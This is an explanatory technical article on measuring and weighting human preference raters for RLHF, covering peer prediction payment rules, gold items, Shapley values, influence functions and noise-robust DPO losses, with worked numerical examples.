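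The proof that honesty pays best assumes that there is one true order, which every rater sees with some error, though raters may differ in accuracy. But someone who prefers short answers and knows that the others prefer long ones would earn more by choosing the long ones. In simulations that satisfied the assumption, honest rankings earned more than random ones throughout the distribution of payments. On the sushi data, the advantage was clear but didn't hold at every level of payment. Payments there also fell steadily as the researchers scrambled one person's ranking.

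### Do the payments track quality?

A payment rule can reward honesty on average and still be a poor measure of any one rater. Suppose two honest raters agree 70% of the time, so that the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule pays 0.2 points per comparison on average. Each payment is −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.68. After 184 comparisons, the average per rater in MultiPref, the standard error of a rater's average payment is about 0.05. A rater who agrees with others 65% of the time would average 0.15, only one standard error lower. Averaging the penalty over many pairs of comparisons, as Shnayder and colleagues suggest, reduces the standard error to a little over 0.03.

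Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, tested how well payments reflect the quality of people's work, a property they call measurement integrity. They simulated classes of 500 students who each graded four classmates' work per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. They also used real grades from four runs of a university algorithms course. In both cases they compared each student's payment with how far that student's grades were from the true ones.

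Most peer prediction rules did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline scores students by how close their grades are to the average grade for the same work. In the simulation, its scores came to track quality almost perfectly as the number of assignments grew. Two peer prediction rules did better than the rest after the researchers added a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability.

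The baseline was easy to exploit, though. Students could improve their rank by moving every grade halfway towards the expected average. When most of the class gave everyone a 10, students benefited from doing the same. Under one of the two improved rules, students gained essentially nothing from any of the strategies tested, but that rule measured quality less well than the baseline.

The best score to use after the fact therefore depends on whether raters can respond to it. If a developer has already paid a flat rate and the raters never knew about the score, resistance to gaming matters little and a simple consensus score may be better. The same score could become misleading if the developer announced that it would determine next month's pay. However, this evidence comes from grades, which have a true answer that a wrong grade can miss by several points. Preference labels carry less information,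 and the true answer may differ between people.

Studies that rewarded real people have had mixed results. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe an experiment at EPFL, a Swiss university, in which students graded quizzes more accurately when a peer prediction rule decided their extra credit than when simpler rules did. They also cite a 2014 experiment in which people learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues mention another 2014 study in which such coordination didn't seem to be a problem, and note that the task had many possible answers, which made it harder to coordinate. Coordination is easier when raters choose between only two responses.

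### Bonuses with a pass mark

Most guarantees in peer prediction concern the average score. They hold if pay rises in proportion to the score and raters care only about their average pay. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, 2025) point out that real payment schemes often use a threshold instead, such as a bonus for everyone above a certain score.

A score threshold can give raters a reason to label dishonestly. Suppose two raters label two comparisons, and the Correlated Agreement mechanism uses each comparison once for the bonus and once for the penalty. A rater who always clicks left scores zero whatever the other rater does. If honest raters agree 70% of the time and choose left half the time, an honest rater gets the lowest possible score, −1, in 4.5% of cases. A worker who would lose the job at −1 is therefore safer always clicking left, even though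 honest labeling has a higher average score.

The paper sets a stronger requirement, that an honest rater be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach the threshold, wherever it is set. For choices between two answers, a method called Enforced Agreement meets this requirement by fixing how often each answer counts. If the target is 50 lefts and 50 rights and a rater chose left 60 times, the method changes ten random left answers to right, then scores the rater on simple agreement with others. A rater who chose left all 100 times would have half of the answers changed at random, and so would agree with others only about half the time.

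In a simulation based on real yes-or-no labels, 50 raters each answered 50 questions, and those who passed a threshold received a fixed bonus. Enforced Agreement produced the desired effort for less money than the other methods tested. The proof still assumes that raters agree more often than chance, so it doesn't protect R4.

### Paying for effort

Another approach checks each rater's work directly and pays according to the result. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who reads carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. A coin flip picks the wrong response half the time, so an $\eta$ of 0.8 corresponds to a flip rate of 0.1. The company can't see $\eta$, but it can check $n$ labels, each of which passes with probability

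$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how much a passed check reveals about effort. If $c$ is 1, a careful rater always passes. If $c$ is 0, everyone passes half the time.

One way to check raters is to compare their labels with an expert's, but this works poorly on close calls, where a careful rater and an expert may well disagree. For three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, reliably identifying careless raters would take 100 to 500 checks per rater, even for an expert who knew exactly how many people preferred each response. They suggest showing the rater some comparisons twice and checking whether the answers match. This prevents differences in taste between rater and expert from affecting the result, and saves the expert's time.

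They argue that careful raters should nearly always repeat their choices, but the memory study casts doubt on this. Its participants repeated their choices 68% of the time, which implies a value of $c\,\eta$ of about 0.36, though the option to call two responses "about the same" makes the figure look worse. For expert checks, OpenAI's researchers agreed with hired raters on summaries 77% of the time, which implies 0.54, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowd workers 63% of the time, which implies 0.26. These figures come from different tasks, but they don't suggest that repeated questions are clearly better than expert checks.

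Repeated questions also fail to detect consistent lazy habits. R3 would pass every time if the responses appeared in the same order, and a rater who always picks the longer response would pass even if the order changed. The model doesn't account for such habits because it assumes that careless raters answer at random.

The second part of the paper covers how to base pay on the checks. It uses a principal-agent model, in which a company (the principal) hires a rater (the agent) whose effort it can't observe. The company announces a contract, and the rater then chooses $\eta$ by weighing the expected pay against the effort. The rater dislikes uncertain pay, and each increase in care takes at least as much effort as the one before.

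The most familiar contract is a base salary plus a bonus for passing at least $k$ of the $n$ checks. It mainly motivates raters who are close to the pass mark, because someone almost certain to pass gains little from more effort. A linear contract avoids this problem because pay rises with every passed check. The paper compares both with an ideal company that can observe effort perfectly. The gap from the ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the bonus contract and $1/n$ under the linear one. If these rates held exactly, raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 would cut the gap by about 56% with a bonus and 75% with linear pay.

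This appears to conflict with the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, in which threshold bonuses could cost less than linear pay. But the simulation fixed the workload and assumed raters cared only about average pay, while the theory assumes raters dislike risk and describes what happens as the number of checks grows. Neither result comes from paying real raters under the two contracts.

### Gold items

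Both contracts work better when each check reveals more about the rater. Gold items hidden among the ordinary comparisons do this, and they are most useful when almost any careful reader would get them right.

Suppose careful raters get 95% of gold items right, and a company pays a bonus for at least 17 correct out of 20. A rater who always reads carefully has a 98% chance of earning the bonus. A rater who reads only half the comparisons and guesses on the rest gets 72.5% right on average and has a 16% chance of earning it. If the company instead uses ordinary comparisons, on which the careful rater agrees with the expert 75% of the time and the half-careful rater 62.5%, it would need about 130 checks to separate the two equally well.

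The calculation assumes that raters can't recognize the gold items. If these are much easier than the other comparisons, or if the same ones keep returning, raters can spot them and be careful only on those. The gold answers must also come from more than one researcher, since researchers disagree too. And because good gold items are clear, they show whether raters are paying attention but reveal little about their judgment on close calls.

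### When everyone uses the same shortcut

Raters can also base their answers on something real but irrelevant. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of students who grade essays by length instead of quality. Length is quick to see and looks the same to everyone, so raters could settle on it without talking to one another.

Suppose careful raters agree 70% of the time. With the order of the responses shuffled, chance agreement is 50%, so these raters score 0.2. If everyone picks the longer response instead, they always agree and score 0.5. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove this advantage, because the longer response is on the left in some comparisons and on the right in others. The mechanism by Shnayder and colleagues is safe only if the intended judgment scores higher than any shortcut, and here it doesn't. The 2026 paper on ordinal agreement lists the same problem as its main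 limitation.

One option is to check a random share of the labels against trusted answers. Raters who simply pick the longer response then lose money whenever a spot check covers a pair in which the longer response is worse, even if they all agree with one another. Spot checks work best when they replace peer prediction. Burrell and Schoenebeck report a theoretical result by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown that combining the two requires more checks than spot-checking alone.

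For example, suppose careful raters match the trusted answer 80% of the time, and raters who pick the longer response match it 60% of the time. The company pays one point for each match, and careful reading takes effort that a rater values at 0.05 points per comparison. If unchecked labels earn a flat rate, careful reading gains 0.2 points on each checked label, so the company must check at least a quarter of the labels to make up for the effort. Now suppose unchecked labels earn a point for agreeing with another rater. Careful raters agree with each other 68% of the time, while raters who all pick the longer response always agree, so they gain 0.32 points more on each unchecked label. The company would then have to check about 71% of the labels before raters as a group were better off reading carefully.

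Raters' labels can also be checked against information the raters didn't produce. In *Data Reliability Scoring*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) score a whole dataset by how strongly its labels are related to an outside observation, without knowing exactly how that observation depends on the truth. For preference data, the observation might be which of the two responses later users copied. A developer could apply the same score to each rater's labels separately.

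The score measures the area or volume spanned by the vectors that describe how often each label occurs with each observation. Suppose users copy the better response 80% of the time, and the left and right responses are each better half the time. Perfect labels give the vectors (0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.4), which span an area of 0.15. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the area falls to 0.09, and if every label is "left", it is zero. Reversing every label leaves the area at 0.15, so the method relies on most labels being right. It would also fail to detect the length shortcut if users tended to copy longer responses for the same bad reasons.

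The paper proves that no score of this kind can always rank datasets by their number of wrong labels. Suppose the left response is correct in 90% of comparisons and 5% of the dataset is mislabeled. If all the errors fall on comparisons where the right response is correct, the area is halved. If they all fall on the other comparisons, it shrinks by only about 6%. Shuffling the responses removes this imbalance, because each side is then correct about half the time.

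## How can a rater's effect on the trained model be measured?

A rater can be accurate and still add little to the model, for instance if everyone else gave the same labels. To measure a rater's effect, a developer can compare the model's score on a chosen test with the score it would have had if that rater's labels had never been in the training data. The difference is the rater's contribution. The developer can find the second score by retraining the model without those labels, or estimate it with less computation.

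### Leaving one rater out

Let $v(S)$ be the score of a model trained only on the labels of a group of raters $S$, and let $N$ be the group of all raters. The leave-one-out contribution of rater $j$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})$$

Training once without each of MultiPref's 227 raters and once with all of them takes 228 trainings, which may be practical with a small reward model. The harder problem is that one rater has very little effect. An average MultiPref rater gave 0.44% of the labels. In Wu's experiment, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. If the effect is proportional, a rater who got every comparison backwards would lower accuracy by about 0.04 points. That is less than one comparison in a test set of 2,000, and two trainings on identical data can easily differ by more. Measuring loss instead of accuracy helps because the loss also changes when the model's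 confidence shifts slightly.

Overlap between raters causes a different problem. Take three invented raters, Maya, Omar and Tess, whose labels produce these results:

| Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Maya's or Omar's alone | 60 |
| Tess's alone | 50 |
| Maya's and Omar's | 64 |
| Tess's and either Maya's or Omar's | 60 |
| All three | 64 |

Leaving out either Maya's or Omar's labels lowers accuracy by 4 points, and leaving out Tess's doesn't change it. These contributions add up to 8 points, although the labels together raised accuracy by 14. The other 6 points come from things the model could learn from either Maya or Omar, so this method credits them to neither rater. If their labels overlapped completely, both would score zero, and a developer who therefore dropped them both would lose everything the model had learned from them.

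### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, deals with overlap by considering every order in which the raters could have joined. Each rater gets credit for the improvement when their labels arrive, and the Shapley value is the average over all orders. Maya adds 10 points if she arrives before Omar and 4 if she arrives after him. Each happens in half of the orders, so her value is 7. Omar's is also 7, and Tess's is 0. For $n$ raters, the formula is

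$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group $S$ arrives before rater $j$.

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, list four axioms that together single out this rule:

- A rater who never changes any group's score gets zero, as Tess does (the null player axiom).
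- Two raters who would add the same amount to every group get the same value (symmetry).
- The values add up to the whole improvement, here $7 + 7 + 0 = 14$ (efficiency).
- If a developer adds two measures together, each rater's value on the total is the sum of their values on the two measures (additivity).

A rater's Shapley value still depends on who else was hired. If ten raters gave identical labels that together raised accuracy by 10 points, each would get 1 point, however careful they were.

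The exact calculation requires the score of every possible group of raters. Three raters form 8 groups, counting the empty one, but MultiPref's 227 raters form more than $10^{68}$. The usual shortcut is to sample random orders of the raters. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 64 orders to value sources of training text. Using 64 orders for MultiPref would take about 14,500 training runs.

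### Nine sources from nine trainings

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, avoided most of the training runs for DPO and related methods. They divided UltraFeedback into nine sources by where the prompts came from. These sources form 511 non-empty groups, but the method trains only one model per source and reconstructs the models for the other groups by addition.

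In their setup, training proceeds through the sources one at a time, and the model from each stage becomes the reference model for the next. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, each source changes the relative log-probabilities of two responses by a fixed amount, whatever came before it. The model for a group $S$ then follows from the starting model $\pi_0$ and the single-source models $\pi_i$:

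$$\log \pi_S(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\big[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which response the model prefers.

Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues compared reconstructed models with trained ones for groups of three, six and nine sources. They used four families of small models, trained mainly with identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO. The average error in the log-probability gap between two responses was at most twice the difference between repeated trainings on the same data. This test measured the accuracy of the reconstructed models, not of the Shapley values, which could be more or less accurate.

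To calculate the values, the researchers let each reconstructed model choose from a fixed set of responses and scored its choices with three reward models. The values were broadly consistent, but for Qwen2.5 models, two sources (ShareGPT and UltraChat) differed from the rest under one of the reward models. A source's value therefore depends partly on who or what judges the responses.

These sources are large collections of prompts with AI-generated labels, not individual raters. A version for MultiPref would require training 227 models, each on about 184 labels. Models trained on so few labels would be noisy, and the reconstruction adds up their errors. If the errors were independent, the typical error for the full group would be about 15 times that of a single model. The developer would also have to sample orders of raters, though each new group would require only some addition and another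 round of scoring.

Training on one rater after another also treats agreement differently from ordinary training on mixed labels. If two raters gave identical labels, training on both sets mixed together leads to the same optimum as training on one set alone, whereas in sequential training the second rater's labels move the model as far again as the first's did. The reconstructed values therefore measure something slightly different from what most developers would want to know.

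### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They start from the finished model and estimate how its parameters would shift if one label counted slightly more. For a validation set with loss $L_{\text{val}}$, the influence of label $i$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters and $\ell_i$ the training loss on label $i$. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ gives the rate at which that loss changes with each parameter, and $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ does the same for the validation loss. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how steeply that average rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, so multiplying by its inverse converts the label's gradient into a shift in the parameters.

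A positive influence means that extra weight on the label would raise the validation loss, so the label is harmful. With $n$ training labels, removing all of rater $j$'s labels changes the validation loss by roughly

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{labels of } j} \mathcal{I}_i$$

A reward model with one parameter shows how this works. Every comparison offers a long and a short response, and the parameter is the reward advantage of the long one. Of 100 training labels, 80 favor the long response, so the model learns to predict an 80% chance that the long response is preferred. One rater gave ten of the labels, all for the short response. The table compares the influence estimate with the result of retraining, for two validation sets written by people with different tastes.

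| Validation choices for the long response | Influence of each of the rater's labels | Estimated change in loss without the rater | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1 | +0.10 | +0.17 |
| 90% | +0.5 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The same ten labels help on one validation set and hurt on the other. The estimates have the right signs but the wrong sizes, because the formula describes the effect of a tiny change in weight, and removing a tenth of the data is a larger change.

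The influences of all 100 labels also add up to zero, because the gradients from the training labels cancel out at the optimum. Some labels will therefore look harmful even if every rater did excellent work. Influence scores can rank raters within a group, but they can't show whether the group's work was good overall.

### Finding biased labels

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. Inverting the Hessian would be impossible at this size, so they used DataInf, an approximation that needs only products between gradients. They also compressed each label's gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB by shuffling its entries, randomly changing their signs and adding them in groups, which roughly preserves those products. For 100,000 labels, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation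 another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression.

They tested whether the scores could find biased labels among 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses. In another, they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. The validation set for the first experiment contained 2,629 comparisons where the better response was concise, and the set for the second contained 171 where it was not sycophantic.

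Detection of flipped labels is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Four simpler methods reached about 0.6. Two of these measured how far a comparison was from the validation examples, and the other two used the reward model's uncertainty. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions also detected more flipped labels than GPT-4o, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy, and more than Gemini-1.5-Pro, by 25.6% and 11.9% respectively. Both language models date from 2024, so a current one might do better.

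An AUC of 0.80 isn't high enough to judge single labels. If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold that caught half of the flipped labels would also flag about 12% of the unflipped ones. Since flipped labels are rare, roughly three out of four flagged labels would not have been flipped. Averaging the scores of a rater's labels should be more informative, although Min and colleagues didn't test this. Under the same assumption, if a fifth of a rater's 184 labels were biased, the rater's average score would be about three standard errors worse than an unbiased rater's.

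The researchers also looked for mistakes in Anthropic's original labels. Reviewers checked the 100 labels that scored as most harmful on the concise validation set and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The scores help find mistakes, but a developer who deleted all 100 of the most harmful labels would also lose the 38 correct ones.

Much of this success depends on a suitable validation set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough for accurate detection, but the AUC for length bias fell to 0.620 when the validation set came from HelpSteer2 instead of Anthropic's data.

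A further experiment used the scores to teach one simulated rater to judge more like another. Both raters judged responses by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice, the expert, used good weights and labeled 432 comparisons, while Bob used poor weights and labeled 8,218. Influence functions identified which of Bob's labels helped or hurt a reward model's performance on Alice's comparisons, and a simple classifier used the difference to adjust his weights. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8% and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2%, while two of the simpler methods lowered both.

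Bob had an easier job than a real rater would. He and Alice gave every response the same scores for correctness and the other qualities, and differed only in how much weight they gave each quality. A real novice may not recognize an incorrect answer. Bob also learned from the scores of all his labels, while a person would probably look at only a few examples.

### The contribution matrix

A developer usually cares about several measures, such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy on code. Repeating the calculation for each measure adds a column to the contribution matrix. With influence functions, each additional column takes little extra compute, because the developer can reuse the compressed gradients of the training labels and only has to compute a new validation gradient.

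For Maya, Omar and Tess, suppose a second test covers safety. Accuracy there is 58 whenever the training data includes Tess's labels and 50 otherwise. The Shapley values are then:

| | General accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | 7 | 0 |
| Omar | 7 | 0 |
| Tess | 0 | 8 |

Without the safety column, Tess would look worthless. The additivity axiom lets the developer combine the columns into a sum weighted by importance. The data can't determine those weights. If safety gets more than seven eighths the weight of general accuracy, Tess becomes the most valuable rater.

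Less visible choices also affect the scores. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that Shapley values depend on models trained on very small groups of data points, which nobody would train in practice. The person doing the calculation has to decide what such groups are worth. One popular software package ignores groups of fewer than five by default.

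A similar rule changes the values in the example. If the developer decides that one rater's labels are too few to train on, every group of one gets the untrained model's score of 50. Maya's and Omar's values for general accuracy then fall from 7 to 5.3 each, and Tess's rises from 0 to 3.3. Tess gains because, when she arrives second, she brings the group up to the minimum size and gets credit for the improvement from the first rater's labels. The rule doesn't affect the final model, but it shifts almost a quarter of the credit for general accuracy to Tess, whose labels didn't improve it.

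### When influence estimates fail

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upward in every direction there. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether three versions of the method could find those sentences. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact itself. A rater could likewise get a high or low score because of a topic that happened to appear in many of their comparisons.

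*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a related study of grammar, checked its method by training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed from the training data. It still warns that influence scores may not predict how large the effect of retraining will be. The language model had only 67 million parameters, and the same check on a much larger one would have been beyond the researchers' resources.

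Xu and colleagues found that influence scores ranked text sources in roughly the reverse order of their usefulness in several domains. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because the experiment was very small. The paper's formula also gives helpful data negative scores, so we would expect a reversed ranking unless the researchers changed the sign before comparing.

Adding up a rater's labels introduces another error. The sum treats each label's effect as independent, but the labels of one person often push the model in the same direction. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for this:

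$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\, u^{\top} H_{\text{val}}\, u, \qquad u = \sum_{i \in \text{labels of } j} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $u$ is the combined push of the rater's labels, and $H_{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The correction grows with the square of the push, so it is largest for raters whose labels all push in the same direction. In the one-parameter example with the 60% validation set, it raises the estimated effect of removing the rater from 0.10 to 0.12, still well below the actual 0.17. When labels are added, the plain sum overestimates the effect. If the rater gave ten more labels for the short response, the predicted fall in loss would be 0.10, but the actual fall would be 0.07.

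Heo and colleagues tested the correction on six combinations of dataset and small model, using groups of similar examples. The correction improved the rank correlation with actual retraining in every case, by up to 0.67. They also used influence scores to choose 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples for training Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the examples with the best individual scores gave an average of 57.3 on seven tasks, worse than the 63.0 from a random choice, probably because many of those examples were redundant. With the correction, the average was 66.9.

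Given these problems, it seems safer to use influence scores to decide which raters to examine than to dismiss anyone based on a score. A developer could retrain without the 20 lowest-scoring raters and compare the result with models trained without 20 randomly chosen raters. This takes only a few training runs, and the effect of 20 raters is easier to detect than the effect of one.

### Contributions as prices

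The Shapley value's axioms describe only how to divide a known total. They aren't enough to show that paying people for their measured contribution is fair, because they don't cover how people behave once they know the rule.

Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, study a market in which sellers report their costs of providing data, and an allocation rule determines how much data each provides. They prove that sellers can gain by misreporting costs if leave-one-out contributions set the payments, and argue that the same holds for Shapley values. For example, if Maya overstates her cost, Omar may be allocated more labels instead. Her leave-one-out payment includes the improvement from his extra labels but doesn't subtract their cost.

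The paper adapts two older payment rules under which sellers do best by reporting their costs honestly. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule subtracts the other sellers' costs as well. The Myerson rule pays a seller's reported cost plus a bonus, and is the cheapest rule that keeps sellers honest and covers their costs. Both rules protect against false cost reports but not against careless or dishonest labels, which the bonus schemes for raters were meant to prevent.

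Raters could exploit the Shapley value by duplicating their labels, without misreporting any costs. If Maya opened a second account and submitted copies of her own labels, each of her accounts would have a value of 4. Her total would rise from 7 to 8, and Omar's would fall from 7 to 6, although the model had learned nothing new. Leave-one-out would give both of Maya's accounts zero, since removing either one would leave the same labels in the other.

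The company can also manipulate the results. Diehl and Wilson show that it takes little computation to search through defensible ways of measuring performance and pick the one that most favors a chosen group. Raters can't easily challenge the choice if they never see the alternatives. Fixing the tests and rules before collecting any labels would remove most of the company's freedom to choose.

### When the model helps create its own training data

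All of these methods treat the other labels as fixed. But many RLHF projects collect labels in batches, and the latest model writes the responses for the next batch. If R4's labels make the model write shorter answers in the first week, the other raters will compare shorter answers in the second. Removing R4 would then also change the comparisons that the other raters label.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to define a contribution in this situation. Replay removes a piece of data and keeps everything collected later, while intervention removes it and lets the changed model collect new data. Rege proves that the two can have opposite signs, so data that looks harmful on replay may have been helpful once its effect on later data is included. Even knowing the result of every possible replay isn't always enough to determine the effect of an intervention.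 The gap between the two becomes small when the model changes only slightly at each step.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of removing training samples on two simulated movement tasks in reinforcement learning. They made one estimate that included how the removal would change later data and one that ignored it. The estimates' correlations with the results of actual retraining were 0.192 and 0.191 on one task, and both were 0.218 on the other. Including the change in later data therefore hardly mattered over the two rounds tested, but the low correlations mean that both estimates predicted the results of retraining poorly.

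The estimates were still useful for filtering. When the researchers trained a language model to produce less toxic text, removing the samples with the most harmful estimated effects made training more than three times as fast. Those samples were the model's own responses, which an automatic classifier had scored. A human label affects the language model less directly, because it first changes the reward model, which then scores thousands of responses the rater never saw.

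## How do scores become training weights, and do they improve the model?

A developer who has estimated each rater's reliability can use the scores in four ways:

1. Drop the least reliable raters and train on everyone else's labels.
2. Relabel each comparison by a weighted vote, as the Dawid-Skene model does.
3. Multiply each label's loss by a weight.
4. Train on a soft label, such as "70% left, 30% right" instead of "left".

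Dropping and relabeling happen before training, and relabeling needs several raters per comparison. A multiplied loss and a soft label work during training and look almost the same on paper. Let $w$ be the estimated probability that a recorded label is right, and $\Delta$ the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The two losses are

$$-\,w \log \sigma(\Delta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\,w \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-w)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

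Suppose $w$ is 0.3 and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 50%. An ordinary label would pull the model toward that choice with a strength of 0.5. Multiplying the loss by $w$ reduces the pull to 0.15 without changing its direction. The soft label sets the target at 30%, so it pulls the model away from the choice with a strength of 0.2. A soft label can therefore correct a wrong label, which a positive multiplier can only weaken. But if the estimate of $w$ is wrong, the soft label can also turn a correct label into a wrong one.

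The rater-specific $\beta_j$ that Liu and colleagues describe also works as a multiplier, because it scales the pull of every label from rater $j$.

### Dropping raters

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) tested dropping the least attentive users in a simulation of chatbot users. Each user chose between an answer from a strong model and one from a weak model. Attentive users should pick the strong model's answer more often, so users' attentiveness can be estimated from their choices even if nobody else saw the same comparison. Cai and Li estimated it with EM and kept the top 80% of users.

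With 400 users and 50 labels each, a filter that kept 80% of users raised the win rate of a DPO-trained model over its starting point in all four settings, from 63% to 67%, 58% to 64%, 67% to 73% and 67% to 68%. The users were simulated and had no individual preferences; they either followed a reward model or chose at random. In two of the settings, exactly 20% of users were careless, so 80% was the ideal share to keep, but a real developer wouldn't know that share. When both answers came from the same model, the filter couldn't use users' choices to tell who was paying attention. The win rate stayed at 59%, while a filter that used the true attentiveness reached 67%.

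Dropping raters also wastes data, since even a rater who flips one label in five provides useful information. Cai and Li found that the best share of users to drop depended on the pool, and that stricter filters worked better when more users were careless.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each rater's loss by a score based on consistency tests, rather than on agreement or a user's preference for the strong model. These tests include checking whether the rater makes the same choice at a later date or after the responses swap places. R3, who always clicks left, would fail the swap test.

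### Methods that ignore the rater

Many methods try to protect training from wrong labels without knowing who gave them. Rater scores are only worth collecting if they work better than these simpler methods.

Label smoothing, called cDPO when applied to DPO, gives every comparison the same soft label. With an assumed flip rate of 0.2, it trains on "80% chosen, 20% rejected". rDPO instead corrects the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on clean labels:

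$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-e)\log\sigma(\Delta) + e\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2e}$$

Wang, Liu and colleagues propose a third loss, UDPO, which puts the flip rate inside the probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big] + \text{constant}$$

This is the Crowd-BT formula with the same flip rate for all raters. The table shows how strongly a single label pushes the model toward the recorded choice under each loss when $e$ is 0.2.

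| Model's probability for the recorded choice | Ordinary DPO | Label smoothing | rDPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Label smoothing subtracts 0.2 from every label's pull on the model and rDPO adds a third, so both adjust suspicious labels by the same amount as all the others. UDPO gives almost no weight to a label when the model strongly favors the other response. Hölder-DPO, another robust loss, also removes the influence of extreme outliers, and it doesn't need an assumed flip rate.

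Label smoothing also worsens the underconfidence that noisy labels cause. When a response should always win, randomly flipping labels at a rate of 0.2 already lowers the model's confidence in it to 80%, and smoothing the flipped labels lowers it to 68%. In the experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, label smoothing had a slightly lower average win rate than plain DPO on both small models (70.7% against 71.4%, and 63.6% against 65.9%). UDPO averaged 85.9% and 79.4%.

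Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove that setting UDPO's flip rate too high is safe, but the proof assumes that the better response would always win if there were no flips. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover comparisons where people's tastes differ. For example, if people preferred one response 60% of the time and there were no flips, assuming a flip rate of 0.2 would turn the 60% into 67%, and a rate of 0.4 would turn it into 100%.

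### Weights for single labels

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (RW-DPO; Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a separate weight for each comparison, still without rater identities. It leaves a label at full weight if the label matches the model's preference or contradicts it only mildly. As the contradiction grows, RW-DPO lowers the weight and can reverse the label completely.

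They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and flipped some of the labels at random. The table shows how often a reward model preferred the result to that of DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so 50% means equally good. (PLC-DPO is a rival method that also corrects individual labels.)

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
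| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO still performed well with 30% of labels flipped, even though they mostly failed to identify the flipped labels. RW-DPO lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones, so at best half of the labels it down-weighted were wrong. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels and performed just as well. Both also beat DPO when no labels were flipped. Part of the benefit may come from making training less aggressive in general, so a higher win rate doesn't prove that a method has identified bad labels.

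Luo and colleagues also prove that one label can reveal only so much. Suppose a developer knows the true reward difference $d$, and a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped. The best possible test then misjudges the label with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

That is 27% for a reward difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. A real developer also has to estimate $d$.

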